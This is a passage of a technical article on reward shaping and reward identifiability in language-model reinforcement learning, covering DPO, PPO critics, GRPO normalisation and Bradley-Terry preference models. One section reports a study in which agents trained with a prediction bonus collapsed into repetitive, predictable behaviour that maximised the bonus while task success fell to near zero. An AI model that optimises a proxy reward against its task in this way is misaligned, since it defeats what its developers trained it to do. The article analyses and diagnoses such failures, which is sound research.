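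At the exact optimum, then, a log-ratio measures a kind of credit: how much a token raises the value V compared with what the reference policy would have written. In the example with two possible answers, V is 0.86 at the prompt and 1 after "thank", so "thank" gets a log-ratio reward of 0.14. The other three tokens are needed for a correct translation, but they get 0 because the reference policy always completes the answer correctly after "thank". With a different reference policy, the same task reward would lead to different credit for each token.

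The theorem does not guarantee this for a trained model. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of token log-ratios over each response. Two models with the same sums on all the training pairs therefore have the same loss, even if one puts the whole sum on the first token and the other spreads it evenly across the response. If the data fixed the probability of every possible response, they would also fix every token's log-ratio, since token probabilities follow from response probabilities. With finite data, the split depends on how the network generalises.

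The original paper offers little evidence that DPO's token rewards generalise usefully. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary about a job offer so that it mentioned a salary of 250k and a management position. The log-ratios singled out the erroneous tokens. They present this as a qualitative observation and call for a larger study. They also found that searching over five candidate continuations raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%, while wider searches produced much longer and worse summaries. Zhong and colleagues provide better evidence, as DPO's token rewards let them train with less data, but this concerns learning speed, which the shaping theorem does not address.

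### Is Attention Based Credit a form of shaping?

Chan and colleagues propose a method called Attention Based Credit, which divides the final score among the tokens. A reward model built on a transformer computes attention weights, which measure how much each token contributes to the representation behind the score. The method averages these weights over the heads of the last layer and rescales them so that the weights α of the generated tokens add up to 1. If the response scores r, token t earns αₜr on top of the original reward. Chan and colleagues argue that this is potential-based shaping with the potential

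Φ(sₜ) = r (α₁ + … + αₜ)

and conclude that the optimal policy cannot change.

This function doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Both the score and the attention weights come from the finished response, so the same prefix can have different values of Φ in different responses. Chan and colleagues consider greedy generation, in which a given policy completes each prefix in only one way. But the potential then depends on the policy, and the theorem requires one potential for all policies. Φ also equals r at the end of the response, where the theorem requires zero.

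The conclusion still holds without a KL penalty, but for a simpler reason. The added rewards sum to r, so each response earns 2r in total, and doubling every return preserves the ranking of policies. With a KL penalty, doubling the reward while keeping the same coefficient β gives the objective 2J(π) − β KL, which has the same optimum as J(π) − (β/2) KL. This is the change from 88% to 98% in the translation example above. A developer who compared the method with ordinary training at the same β might mistake the effect of a weaker penalty for the benefit of better token rewards.

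Chan and colleagues avoid this in their experiments. They take a weighted average of the redistributed and the original reward, which keeps each response's total at r, and they use the same KL target for all methods. When the task was to write positive film reviews, their method's average reward during training was 8.32, compared with 7.21 for the ordinary reward and 6.60 for spreading the score evenly over all tokens. In dialogue, their method averaged 6.55, compared with 5.78 for the ordinary reward and 6.44 for the even spread, so attention contributed little of the gain there.

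Splitting a response's score among its tokens by attention weight can distort the updates even when the total stays the same, because each token's reward depends on the finished response. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward, assuming the token cannot affect earlier rewards. Suppose the last token decides whether the response scores 1 or 0 and has an attention weight of 0.3. The other 70% of the score goes to earlier tokens, so the last token gets credit for 0.3 instead of 1.

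*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) redistributes the score in a way that satisfies the theorem. It runs the reward model on every prefix and rewards each token with the change in the score. The potential is the score of the prefix, which doesn't depend on later tokens, and the last token's reward subtracts the potential of the prefix before it. A response's total reward is therefore its original score minus the score of the prompt alone. The token rewards satisfy the Markov property because the current prefix contains the previous one, though Li and colleagues say that depending on both prefixes violates it. Reward models learn from complete responses and may score partial ones badly, which could slow learning but cannot change the best policy. In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, this method did better than ordinary PPO, while Attention Based Credit did worse.

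### Length penalties, format bonuses and clipping

Many common additions to the reward do not add up to the same total for every answer, so they can change which answer is best. A penalty of 0.15 per token subtracts 0.3 from a two-token answer and 0.6 from a four-token answer. If "thank you" has a reward of 0.8 and "thank you very much" has a reward of 1, the shorter answer now scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. The developer may want this, but it is a new objective, and the shaping theorem gives no guarantee if the penalty is the wrong size.

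Format bonuses work the same way. A developer may add 0.2 when the model puts its answer between the required tags. For this to be valid shaping, the reward function would have to subtract the 0.2 at the end, and then the best policy would not need to use the tags unless the task reward required them. Even a small bonus can have a large effect. With β = 0.04, the value from the original GRPO work, an extra 0.2 makes a response exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as an otherwise equal one.

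Reward clipping replaces every score above a cap with the cap itself. For a single prompt and an unrestricted policy, the best response stays among the best, although worse responses may now tie with it. When a network has to trade off performance between prompts, clipping can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy scores 3 on one prompt and 0 on another, while a second policy scores 1 on both. The first has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. With a cap of 1, its average falls to 0.5, below the second policy's. Skalse and colleagues show that even changes that preserve the order of all rewards can alter the optimal policy, because expected returns depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

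## Is shaping still harmless under the training algorithms in use?

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy if the potential is zero wherever generation stops. But training only moves towards a good policy through many small updates, each using advantages estimated from a batch of sampled responses. If the shaping bonuses do not cancel in that estimate, they can change the direction of the update even though the best policy is the same.

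### Complete returns

The simplest policy gradient methods credit each token with all the reward from that token to the end of the response. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the shaped return from state sₜ is

(rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … ) − Φ(sₜ).

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the potential acts here as a baseline, a number that does not depend on the next token and is subtracted from the return. Subtracting the potential, like subtracting the value of the state, changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its mean.

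In the translation example from the first section, the model has written "many" and adds either "thanks", for a reward of 0.5, or "you", for a reward of 0, each with probability 0.5. With a softmax table, a sample changes the score of "thanks" in proportion to the credit times 0.5 if the model wrote "thanks", or times −0.5 if it wrote "you". Without shaping, these contributions are 0.25 and 0. A potential of 0.25, the true value of the state, makes both 0.125, which removes the sampling noise. A potential of 2 makes them −0.75 and +1. The average is 0.125 in all three cases, but with a potential of 2, a small batch can easily lower the score of "thanks" when it should raise it.

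GRPO usually gives each response a single score. Valid shaping then has no effect, because it lowers every score in the group by the same amount, Φ(prompt), and subtracting the group mean removes that shift. A developer who wants the shaping bonuses to affect GRPO training has to apply them at each step.

### A learned critic

PPO usually computes advantages with the method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced, generalised advantage estimation. It measures how much the critic's estimate V changes at each step,

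δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and sets the advantage to δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline. Below 1 the estimate is less noisy, but an inaccurate critic biases it.

Adding a shaping bonus turns δₜ into

rₜ + [V(sₜ₊₁) + Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V(sₜ) + Φ(sₜ)].

Training on shaped rewards with the critic V therefore gives the same advantages as training on the original rewards with the critic V + Φ. The critic's errors also match, because the shaped return minus V equals the original return minus (V + Φ), so shaping has the same effect as starting the critic from different values.

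Wiewiora proved the original version of this result in 2003 for Q-learning, which stores a value for every state and action in a table. One learner receives the bonuses, and another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every value in state s. Given the same experience, every update changes both tables by the same amount. Because the extra Φ(s) is equal for all actions in a state, the two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, and so generate experience with the same distribution. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict" because the learners must see the same samples, but the matching distributions make this requirement less restrictive. The table is the more serious restriction, and Wiewiora left open the case of a limited representation of states. For a critic network, the argument still works if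 the developer adds Φ to the network's output as a fixed term. Training the initial weights to approximate Φ is not equivalent, because different weights generalise differently.

The critic's starting values matter until it has adapted to the potential. Suppose the critic starts at zero, and the potential is 0.3 at the prompt, 0.4 if the first token is "thank" and 0.8 if it is "many". With λ = 0, the first update credits "thank" with 0.1 and "many" with 0.5, although their true advantages are +0.26 and −0.39. The error disappears once the critic has learned the value minus the potential. Long responses can have the same problem even when λ is close to 1. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95^100, about 0.6%, in the credit for a token 100 positions earlier, so at first almost all of that token's credit comes from the critic and the potential.

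Shaping can fail even with a perfect potential if the learner's initial Q-values are wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal value function as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. A Q-learner with initial Q-values of 0 quickly found the way to the goal, while learners that started from −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

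In language model training, the effect seems to be short-lived. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports that a standard PPO critic takes 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Nikulkov trained a reward model whose score at every token predicts the final score, which gives PPO an accurate critic from the start. The resulting language model was no better, as a judge model preferred it in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO model in 34.3%. But using the frozen reward model as the critic cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while an ordinary critic trains did clearly worse than training both together.

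### Normalising each step within a group

The cancellation fails if an algorithm treats each step as a separate sample and normalises all the steps in a group together. Suppose two attempts at a task both fail, with bonuses of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3 in the first and −0.1, +0.4 and −0.3 in the second. Both totals are zero, so ordinary GRPO would give both attempts zero advantage. But pooling the six steps gives a standard deviation of 0.26 and advantages of +0.77, +0.39, −1.16, −0.39, +1.55 and −1.16. Training then strongly reinforces the middle step of the second attempt, even though that attempt failed. Making the bonuses ten times smaller leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

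*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied this failure in 74 preregistered training arms with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models acted as agents in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and a synthetic puzzle environment with hidden rules. At each step the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as the agent's location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The bonus for step t was c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φₜ is the score and c was usually 0.1. At that value of c, the bonuses add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, while success in ALFWorld earns 10.

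The training software pooled the steps of all four attempts in a group, up to 200 samples. If every attempt fails, all samples have the same task reward C, and sample i has a total reward of C + csᵢ, where sᵢ is its change in prediction score. With s̄ and σₛ for the mean and standard deviation of these changes, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (C + csᵢ − C − cs̄) / (cσₛ + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ.

The coefficient c cancels if cσₛ is much larger than ε, a constant of 10⁻⁶ that prevents division by zero, and if the bonus varies more than the reward's small penalty for invalid actions. If the penalty dominates instead, c again has no influence, so whether the bonus or the penalty drives training cannot be determined from the formula alone. Wang's baseline runs had the same penalty and never collapsed, which suggests that the prediction reward caused the collapse.

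All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the division by the standard deviation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but almost never succeeding. One collapsed model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy model, and visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that avoids surprise would not stay in a dark room. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, averaged over the last six checks during training.

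| Training run | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, c = 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, c = 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, c = 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, groups without a success dropped | 39.6% |
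| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% |

The largest advantages in failed groups were between 7 and 9 for all three values of c, as the formula predicts. Removing only the division restored baseline performance, but the prediction reward still didn't improve on a run without it. The random bonus did considerable damage but didn't cause a complete collapse, probably because the policy had no way to increase it.

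The collapse reinforces itself. As the agent becomes more predictable, it succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures, and in those groups the bonus supplies most of the training signal. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse. With 4, 8 and 16 attempts per group, success reached zero after 85, 135 and 80 training steps respectively. Removing the division after a collapse left success at zero for the next 50 steps.

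The problem can occur without groups of outright failures, as it does in WebShop, where the task reward is a continuous score. On a small catalogue, the success rate was 1.0% with the prediction reward and 60.4% without it. Wang attributes this to prediction scores varying more than task scores within a group. In the synthetic environment, the smallest model started barely above chance, so its success rate had little room to fall.

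Three other algorithms trained with the same reward on ALFWorld without collapsing. PPO reached 37.5% success, though there is no matching baseline. RLOO, which subtracts a group mean but does not divide by a standard deviation, reached 40.6%, compared with 44.8% without the reward. REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2%. A batch usually contains some successes, so its rewards differ by 10 and a bonus of 0.1 remains small after the division. A variant of GRPO that still divided by the standard deviation within each group collapsed.

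The shaping theorem does not apply to this reward, so these results do not contradict it. The potential scored the policy's own predictions, so it depended on the policy. We could count each prediction as part of the state, but the bonuses would still add up to c(Φ_T − Φ₀), which varies between attempts at the same task. An agent could then gain by making a bad first prediction and a good last one. Setting the final potential to zero would not have been enough to make the updates safe, as the example with two failed attempts shows. Wang did not test a potential that satisfies the theorem, so our conclusions about that case rest on the algebra alone.

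The evidence comes from one author, one model family and one kind of prediction reward. Most diagnostic runs used a single random seed and a quarter of the usual training budget, and three of the 74 arms had not finished when the paper appeared. The collapse is too large and consistent to be noise, and when Wang re-evaluated the main runs on 140 games, the collapsed models still won almost none. The smaller differences in the table are less certain.

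*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the update size to each prompt. This is reasonable when rewards within a group differ because some attempts did the task better than others. But when every attempt in a group failed, any difference comes from the other terms in the reward.

### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential is easiest to analyse if it stays fixed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose such a potential in *Length Value Model*. Their model predicts how much text remains, on a scale from −1 to 0. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value is −0.39 for a prefix with 500 tokens to go and −0.10 for one with 100 to go. They propose freezing the model and using its output as the potential, which is set to zero at the end of the text. This would reward tokens that bring the response closer to its end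 without making short answers better overall.

Any function can serve as a potential, so it doesn't matter that the length model learned from discounted values while language model training usually doesn't discount returns. Zhang and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning with this bonus, so it is unknown whether it speeds up training.

The standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. The best policy still stays the same if each response uses one version of the potential throughout. But as Müller and Kudenko note, shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing a different starting value. With a critic, it is more like restarting repeatedly. A critic that has adapted to the old potential has learned V − Φ_old. When the developer switches to Φ_new, the sum of critic and potential jumps from V to V + Φ_new − Φ_old,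 and with λ < 1 the advantages are biased until the critic catches up.

A learned bonus can change which policy is best even if it is frozen. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a bonus on a range of tasks, freezes it and adds it to the reward model's score. Freezing the text encoder as well raised the win rate on a chat benchmark to 90.8%, from 87.1% when the encoder changed along with the policy. Chu claims that the bonus preserves the best policy because it is a sum of differences in potential. With γ = 1, however, that sum is φ(finished response) − φ(prompt), and nothing sets the first term to zero. If it were zero, every response to a prompt would get the same bonus. GRPO would then remove the bonus when it subtracted the group mean, and the bonus could not have raised the win rate from 84.3% to 90.8%. A changed reward better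 explains the improvement. The new reward may well be better, but the shaping theorem does not guarantee that it is harmless.

### Rewards for progress

Some process rewards, which score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer, measure progress towards a correct answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step by how much it changes the chance that another model, the prover μ, would go on to solve the problem:

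A^μ(s, a) = V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s).

This is a difference in potential, but the potential of a finished solution is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The differences therefore add up to R − V^μ(prompt), where R is the correctness reward. If a developer adds α times these bonuses and uses complete returns, each solution's total reward is (1 + α)R minus a constant. The average gradient is then 1 + α times as large and points in the same direction.

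Setlur and colleagues avoid this cancellation by crediting each step only with its own progress. Their update uses

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where Q^π is the current policy's chance of success after the step. This can change which step the update favours. Suppose one step gives the policy a 60% chance of success and the prover 20%, while an alternative gives them 50% and 40%. With α = 1, the alternative scores 0.1 higher, although the policy itself is less likely to succeed after it.

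The choice of prover is therefore crucial. If the policy is its own prover, the bonus doesn't change the direction of the update. A very strong prover can solve the problem after almost any step, and a very weak one after almost none, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues found that provers weaker than the policy can be useful, as long as their chance of success varies with the step the policy takes, and the steps that raise it are broadly the ones that raise the policy's own chance.

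Their results are good evidence that such rewards can work. On mathematics problems with Gemma 2 models, training with progress rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than training with an outcome-only reward model, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier process rewards with automatic labels had gained only 1 to 2%. The shaping theorem does not explain this success, because the theorem relies on the added rewards cancelling out, and the update works by preventing that.

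Wang tested a different progress reward, which rewarded each improvement in prediction accuracy but did not penalise declines. The agent scored 28.1% on ALFWorld, well below the baseline of 49.5%. Prediction accuracy levelled off at an average of 92% but kept fluctuating, so the agent could earn the bonus again after every dip. This suggests that one-sided bonuses can be harmful under group normalisation, but it is weak evidence about the method of Setlur and colleagues, which measures progress on the task itself and also penalises steps that make success less likely.

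### What a practitioner can check

A developer can test much of this on one saved batch before training starts. The first check is that the bonuses add up to the same total for every response to a given prompt, including responses cut off at the length limit. The developer can then compute the advantages with and without the bonuses. For GRPO with one score per response, the two sets should be identical. With complete returns, they should differ by exactly Φ(sₜ) at each state, before any normalisation. With a critic, the shaped rewards and V should give the same advantages as the original rewards and V + Φ.

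It also helps to make the bonus ten times smaller and look at groups in which every attempt earned the same task reward. If the advantages in those groups barely change, the normalisation is cancelling the bonus coefficient, so tuning that coefficient will not help. The best-supported remedy is to remove the division by the standard deviation. Normalising the bonus separately and capping its influence was less successful, with 31.2% and 42.2% in Wang's two runs.

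During training, the developer should log task success separately from the shaped reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) flag runs with an average shaped reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. They tested this rule on small agents in grid worlds and found that it sometimes raises false alarms, so the thresholds will need adjusting for language models. It also helps to track the share of groups without a success and how much of each group's reward spread comes from the bonus.

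For prediction rewards, Wang proposes an alarm that combines three signs: less varied output, prediction accuracy of at least 95%, and episodes that run close to the step limit. It flagged all three collapses in a held-out set, 13 to 73 training steps in advance, with one possible false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Less varied output alone was not a reliable sign, because it also occurred temporarily in some successful runs.

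## Does preference data determine the reward?

The shaping results take the reward as given. For tasks without an automatic checker, developers have to infer it from people's choices between responses, usually by fitting the Bradley-Terry model. If people choose exactly as this model assumes, unlimited labels would determine almost everything about the reward. The data that developers actually collect determine much less, and the rest depends on the structure of the network.

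### One free constant per prompt

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of people who prefer one response to another determines the gap between the two rewards:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that y₁ beats y₂. If 62% of people prefer "thank you" to "many thanks", the gap is 0.5.

Adding the same number c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the reward gaps between those responses unchanged, so no amount of preference data can distinguish rewards of 1 and 0.5 from rewards of 11 and 10.5. Such shifts are the only changes to the reward that preserve the preference probabilities. If two rewards r and r′ imply the same probabilities, they have the same gaps. For any fixed response y₀ and every other response y, r′(x, y) − r(x, y) must then equal r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀), which depends only on x.

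People don't have to compare every pair of responses, because reward differences add. If response A scores 0.5 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A scores 1.5 above C. But a chain of comparisons must connect any two responses to the same prompt. The argument uses only subtraction, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a table.

### The scale depends on the noise

The constant c(x) shifts the rewards but does not stretch them. The scale is fixed only if we know how noisy people's choices are. A more general version of the model is

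P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( κ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ),

where a larger κ means that choices follow the reward more reliably. The data depend only on the product κr. A developer who assumes κ = 1 when the true value is 2 will learn a reward twice as large as the true one.

An error in the reward's scale has the same effect as a wrong KL coefficient β, because doubling the reward changes the Gibbs policy just as halving β does. Doubling β as well restores the intended policy. A developer who tunes β by looking at the resulting policy therefore corrects for the unknown scale without measuring it, but one who copies β from a project with different labellers does not.

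With several labellers, even the direction of the reward can be uncertain. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each labeller a separate κ, which is negative for someone who consistently prefers the worse option. Reversing the reward and the sign of every κ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The paper proves that if the labellers' comparisons overlap enough and the largest |κ| is set to 1, the probabilities determine the reward up to an additive constant and this reversal. Its method chooses the direction by assuming that most labellers are reliable. In synthetic tests where that was true, it chose correctly about 99% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming that κ is positive.

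### Fragments and complete responses

So far the reward has been a single score for a whole response. Skalse and colleagues study what can be learned from comparisons about the reward of each step, assuming γ < 1, finitely many states and a known κ.

Their Theorem 3.8 shows that comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour, which can start in any state and have any length, determine the reward of every possible transition, with no free constant. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose reward is 0. If the step has reward R, it is preferred with probability p = σ(κR), so R = (1/κ) log( p/(1 − p) ). It is hard to imagine a labeller making such comparisons for text. They would have to decide whether adding "you" after "thank" is better than adding nothing, judging that token alone and ignoring where it might lead.

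Comparisons between complete trajectories from a starting state determine the reward of all reachable transitions only up to potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state (Theorem 3.9). The proof compares each trajectory with one reference trajectory, which determines all returns up to a single additive constant. It then shows that two rewards whose returns differ by a constant must be related by this kind of shaping.

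For text with γ = 1, any change to the token rewards can be written as a difference of potentials. If every finished response's total reward is k lower under the second reward function, a potential that starts at k ends at 0 for every response, as valid shaping requires.

Theorem 3.9 includes comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, so all starting states must share one potential. Language model data normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own starting potential. This potential is the negative of the free constant.

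As with DPO's log-ratios, comparisons of complete responses don't determine how the reward is divided among the tokens. The best policy is the same for every division, but a developer who wants token-level rewards from preference data has to get the division from another source, such as the structure of the reward model.

### Why noisy choices reveal more

If people always chose the response with the higher reward, their choices would reveal only the order of the rewards. They would choose "thank you" over "many thanks" every time, whether its reward were higher by 0.01 or by 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes choose the response with the lower reward, but less often as the gap grows, so the frequency of these choices measures the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons therefore leave the reward more ambiguous than noisy ones.

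A correct ranking of responses is enough for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to get this ranking right. But the size of the gaps between rewards also matters for the KL-regularised objective, and when a policy has to trade quality on one prompt against quality on another. For example, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 rank three answers in the same order as rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. If β = 0.25 and the reference policy gives the answers equal probability, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective gives the middle answer a probability of 12% in the first case and 40% in the second.

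The measurement also depends on the exact shape of the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 95% preference implies a reward gap three times as large as a 73% preference does. If the noise were Gaussian, it would be 2.7 times as large. A 99.9% preference implies a gap 6.9 times as large as the 73% one under Bradley-Terry, but 5.0 times as large under Gaussian noise.

Sun and colleagues describe one possible source of the noise. Each labeller has fixed biases and always makes the same choice for a given pair, but the biases vary between people in exactly the way that produces the logistic function. If so, asking the same person about the same pair again reveals nothing new, and measuring a gap requires many people.

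Some datasets contain almost no noise by design. In one common method, a model generates N responses, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a rejected response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns if the judge never makes a mistake. When the rejected response is an independent sample from the same model, the fitted reward is

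log( P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x) ) + c(x),

where P_best is the distribution of the judge's picks and P_base is the model's own distribution. If no single response is very likely, this is approximately (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. A response at the 90th percentile then scores 1.8 above the median response for N = 4 and 8.8 above it for N = 16. The order is right, but the size of the gap depends on N and on the response's rank. How much better people find the response has no influence.

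If the rejected response comes from the same N candidates as the chosen one, the better response in a pair is always the chosen one. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' fitted rewards grows, so the fitted reward has no finite optimum unless the developer limits its size.

### Where the constant matters

Most training methods compare only responses to the same prompt, so the unknown constant for each prompt doesn't affect them. Like the prompt's potential in reward shaping, it changes neither the Gibbs policy nor GRPO's advantages. When GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the unknown scale cancels too. In best-of-n sampling, the constant shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so the same response is selected.

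PPO handles the constant less cleanly because its critic has to learn c(x) for each prompt. Suppose c(x) = 5, the critic starts at zero, and generalised advantage estimation uses λ = 0.95. The constant then adds 3.0 to the advantage estimate of a token with 10 more tokens after it, but only 1.8 if there are 20. Until the critic has learned the constant, a positive c(x) pushes the model towards shorter responses and a negative c(x) towards longer ones.

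Comparing scores across prompts is a more serious problem, because preferences between responses to the same prompt don't determine whether a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another. A developer who looks for the prompts with the lowest average score and trains more on them is relying on a comparison that the data don't support. Comparing two models on the same set of prompts is safe, since each prompt's constant cancels in the difference.

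Thresholds have the same problem. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2 and 1, two answers to another score −1 and −2, and a developer keeps only answers above 0 as training data. The developer then keeps both answers to the first prompt and drops both answers to the second. Adding 3 to both scores for the second prompt would not change how well the scores fit the preference data, but the developer would then keep those answers too. A cap on the reward is also a threshold, so the arbitrary constants determine which prompts lose information to clipping.

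Developers sometimes combine several reward models to make errors less likely. The constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean score, because the mean of several constants is another constant, though models with a larger scale get more weight. But the constants can change which answer wins if developers take the minimum. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.5. The minimum is 0 for both answers. If we add 10 to both of the second model's scores, the first model determines the minimum and A wins. If we subtract 10, the second model determines it and B wins. The median can change in the same way. This happens only when the models disagree about the gap between the two answers' scores, but developers combine models because of such disagreements.

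A simple remedy is to have each model score the same reference responses to the prompt, then subtract the mean of those scores from every score that model gives for the prompt. A threshold on the adjusted scores then also has a clear meaning, since each one measures how much better a response is than the average reference response, though not its absolute quality.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a way to calculate how large an error the ambiguity can cause. They consider every reward consistent with the data and choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the gap between the best and worst answers is 0.6 for one prompt and 0.2 for another. The best answer to the first prompt then has a reward between 0.6 and 1, and the best answer to the second has one between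 0.2 and 1. The difference between them can be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the safest estimate is 0.2, which could be off by as much as 0.6. For a choice between answers to the same prompt, the possible error is zero.

### One comparison per prompt

All of this assumes we know the exact probability of each choice, but we have to estimate it from labels. Estimating a reward gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 requires about 430 labels on the same pair. A gap of 3 requires about 2,200 for the same standard error, because labelers rarely choose the response with the lower reward.

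With few labels, the best-fitting reward may not be finite. If A has beaten B once and the two have no other comparisons, the likelihood is σ(r(A) − r(B)), which keeps rising as the gap grows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the exact condition for a finite and unique estimate in the tabular case, which Zermelo proved in 1929 and Ford in 1957. If we draw an arrow from each winner to the loser, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. When this condition holds, an iterative method also due to Zermelo converges to the estimate from any starting point, as Han, Lu and Xu (2026) note in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*.

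The condition fails if two groups of items are never compared with each other, because the data can't determine which group is better. It also fails if one group wins every comparison against the other, because the fitted gap between them becomes infinite and the fitted probability of an item from the losing group winning is zero.

Typical preference data for language models fail in both ways. Each prompt has two responses and one label, so the graph consists of thousands of separate pairs with a single arrow each. A few more labels per pair would not reliably give every pair arrows in both directions. If the true preference is 73%, five labels on the same pair all agree 21% of the time. Having one person rank several responses doesn't help either, because the top response has beaten all the others and the bottom one has beaten none.

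Reward modelling usually has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating N scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of competing models. It had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model appeared in about 26,000.

A reward model can still work because its parameters are shared, so a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of others. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The model's predictions about new responses depend entirely on this sharing, and the tabular theorems don't guarantee that those predictions are correct.

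The features also determine how the model sets the free constant. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in every same-prompt comparison, so training never changes its weight. But suppose the reward depends on the number of correct steps in a solution, and training on same-prompt comparisons gives each correct step a weight of 0.5. The model will then score a solution with six correct steps 1.5 higher than a solution with three correct steps to a different problem. This comparison across prompts rests on an assumption that same-prompt data cannot test, namely that a correct step is worth the same everywhere and nothing else about the prompt matters.

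The estimate can still diverge when parameters are shared. If a network is flexible enough to predict every label in the training set, increasing all the gaps still reduces the loss. The scale of the reward, which is identifiable in theory, then depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large weights. For a single pair in a table, training ten times as long in small steps adds about 2.3 to the gap. This dependence is another reason to tune β for each reward model.

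### How far do the labels generalise?

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on text embeddings learns the true reward differences as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that choice probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. They conclude that the fitted reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. But the error in the theorem is an average over pairs like those in the training data. If each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, the result still allows a different constant for each prompt.

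The theorem also gives no usable sample size. Apart from logarithmic factors, its bound on the prediction error shrinks as n^(−a/(a+d)), where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding and a is larger for smoother rewards. With a = 4 and d = 2,000, halving this term would take more than 10^150 times as much data. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer directions, but the bound still depends on d.

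Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a more informative analysis based on two quantities. The first is the margin, the gap between the true rewards of two responses. A reward model orders a pair correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. A pair with a large margin is therefore easy to order correctly, even though the margin's exact size is hard to measure.

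The second is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test data. Suppose every training pair consists of a long correct answer and a short wrong one. A reward for length and a reward for correctness then make the same predictions on the training data, but they disagree about a short correct answer. Connectivity is zero in this case. In general, it is

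λ = min over f, g of E_train[ ( Δf − Δg )² ] / Var_test( f − g ),

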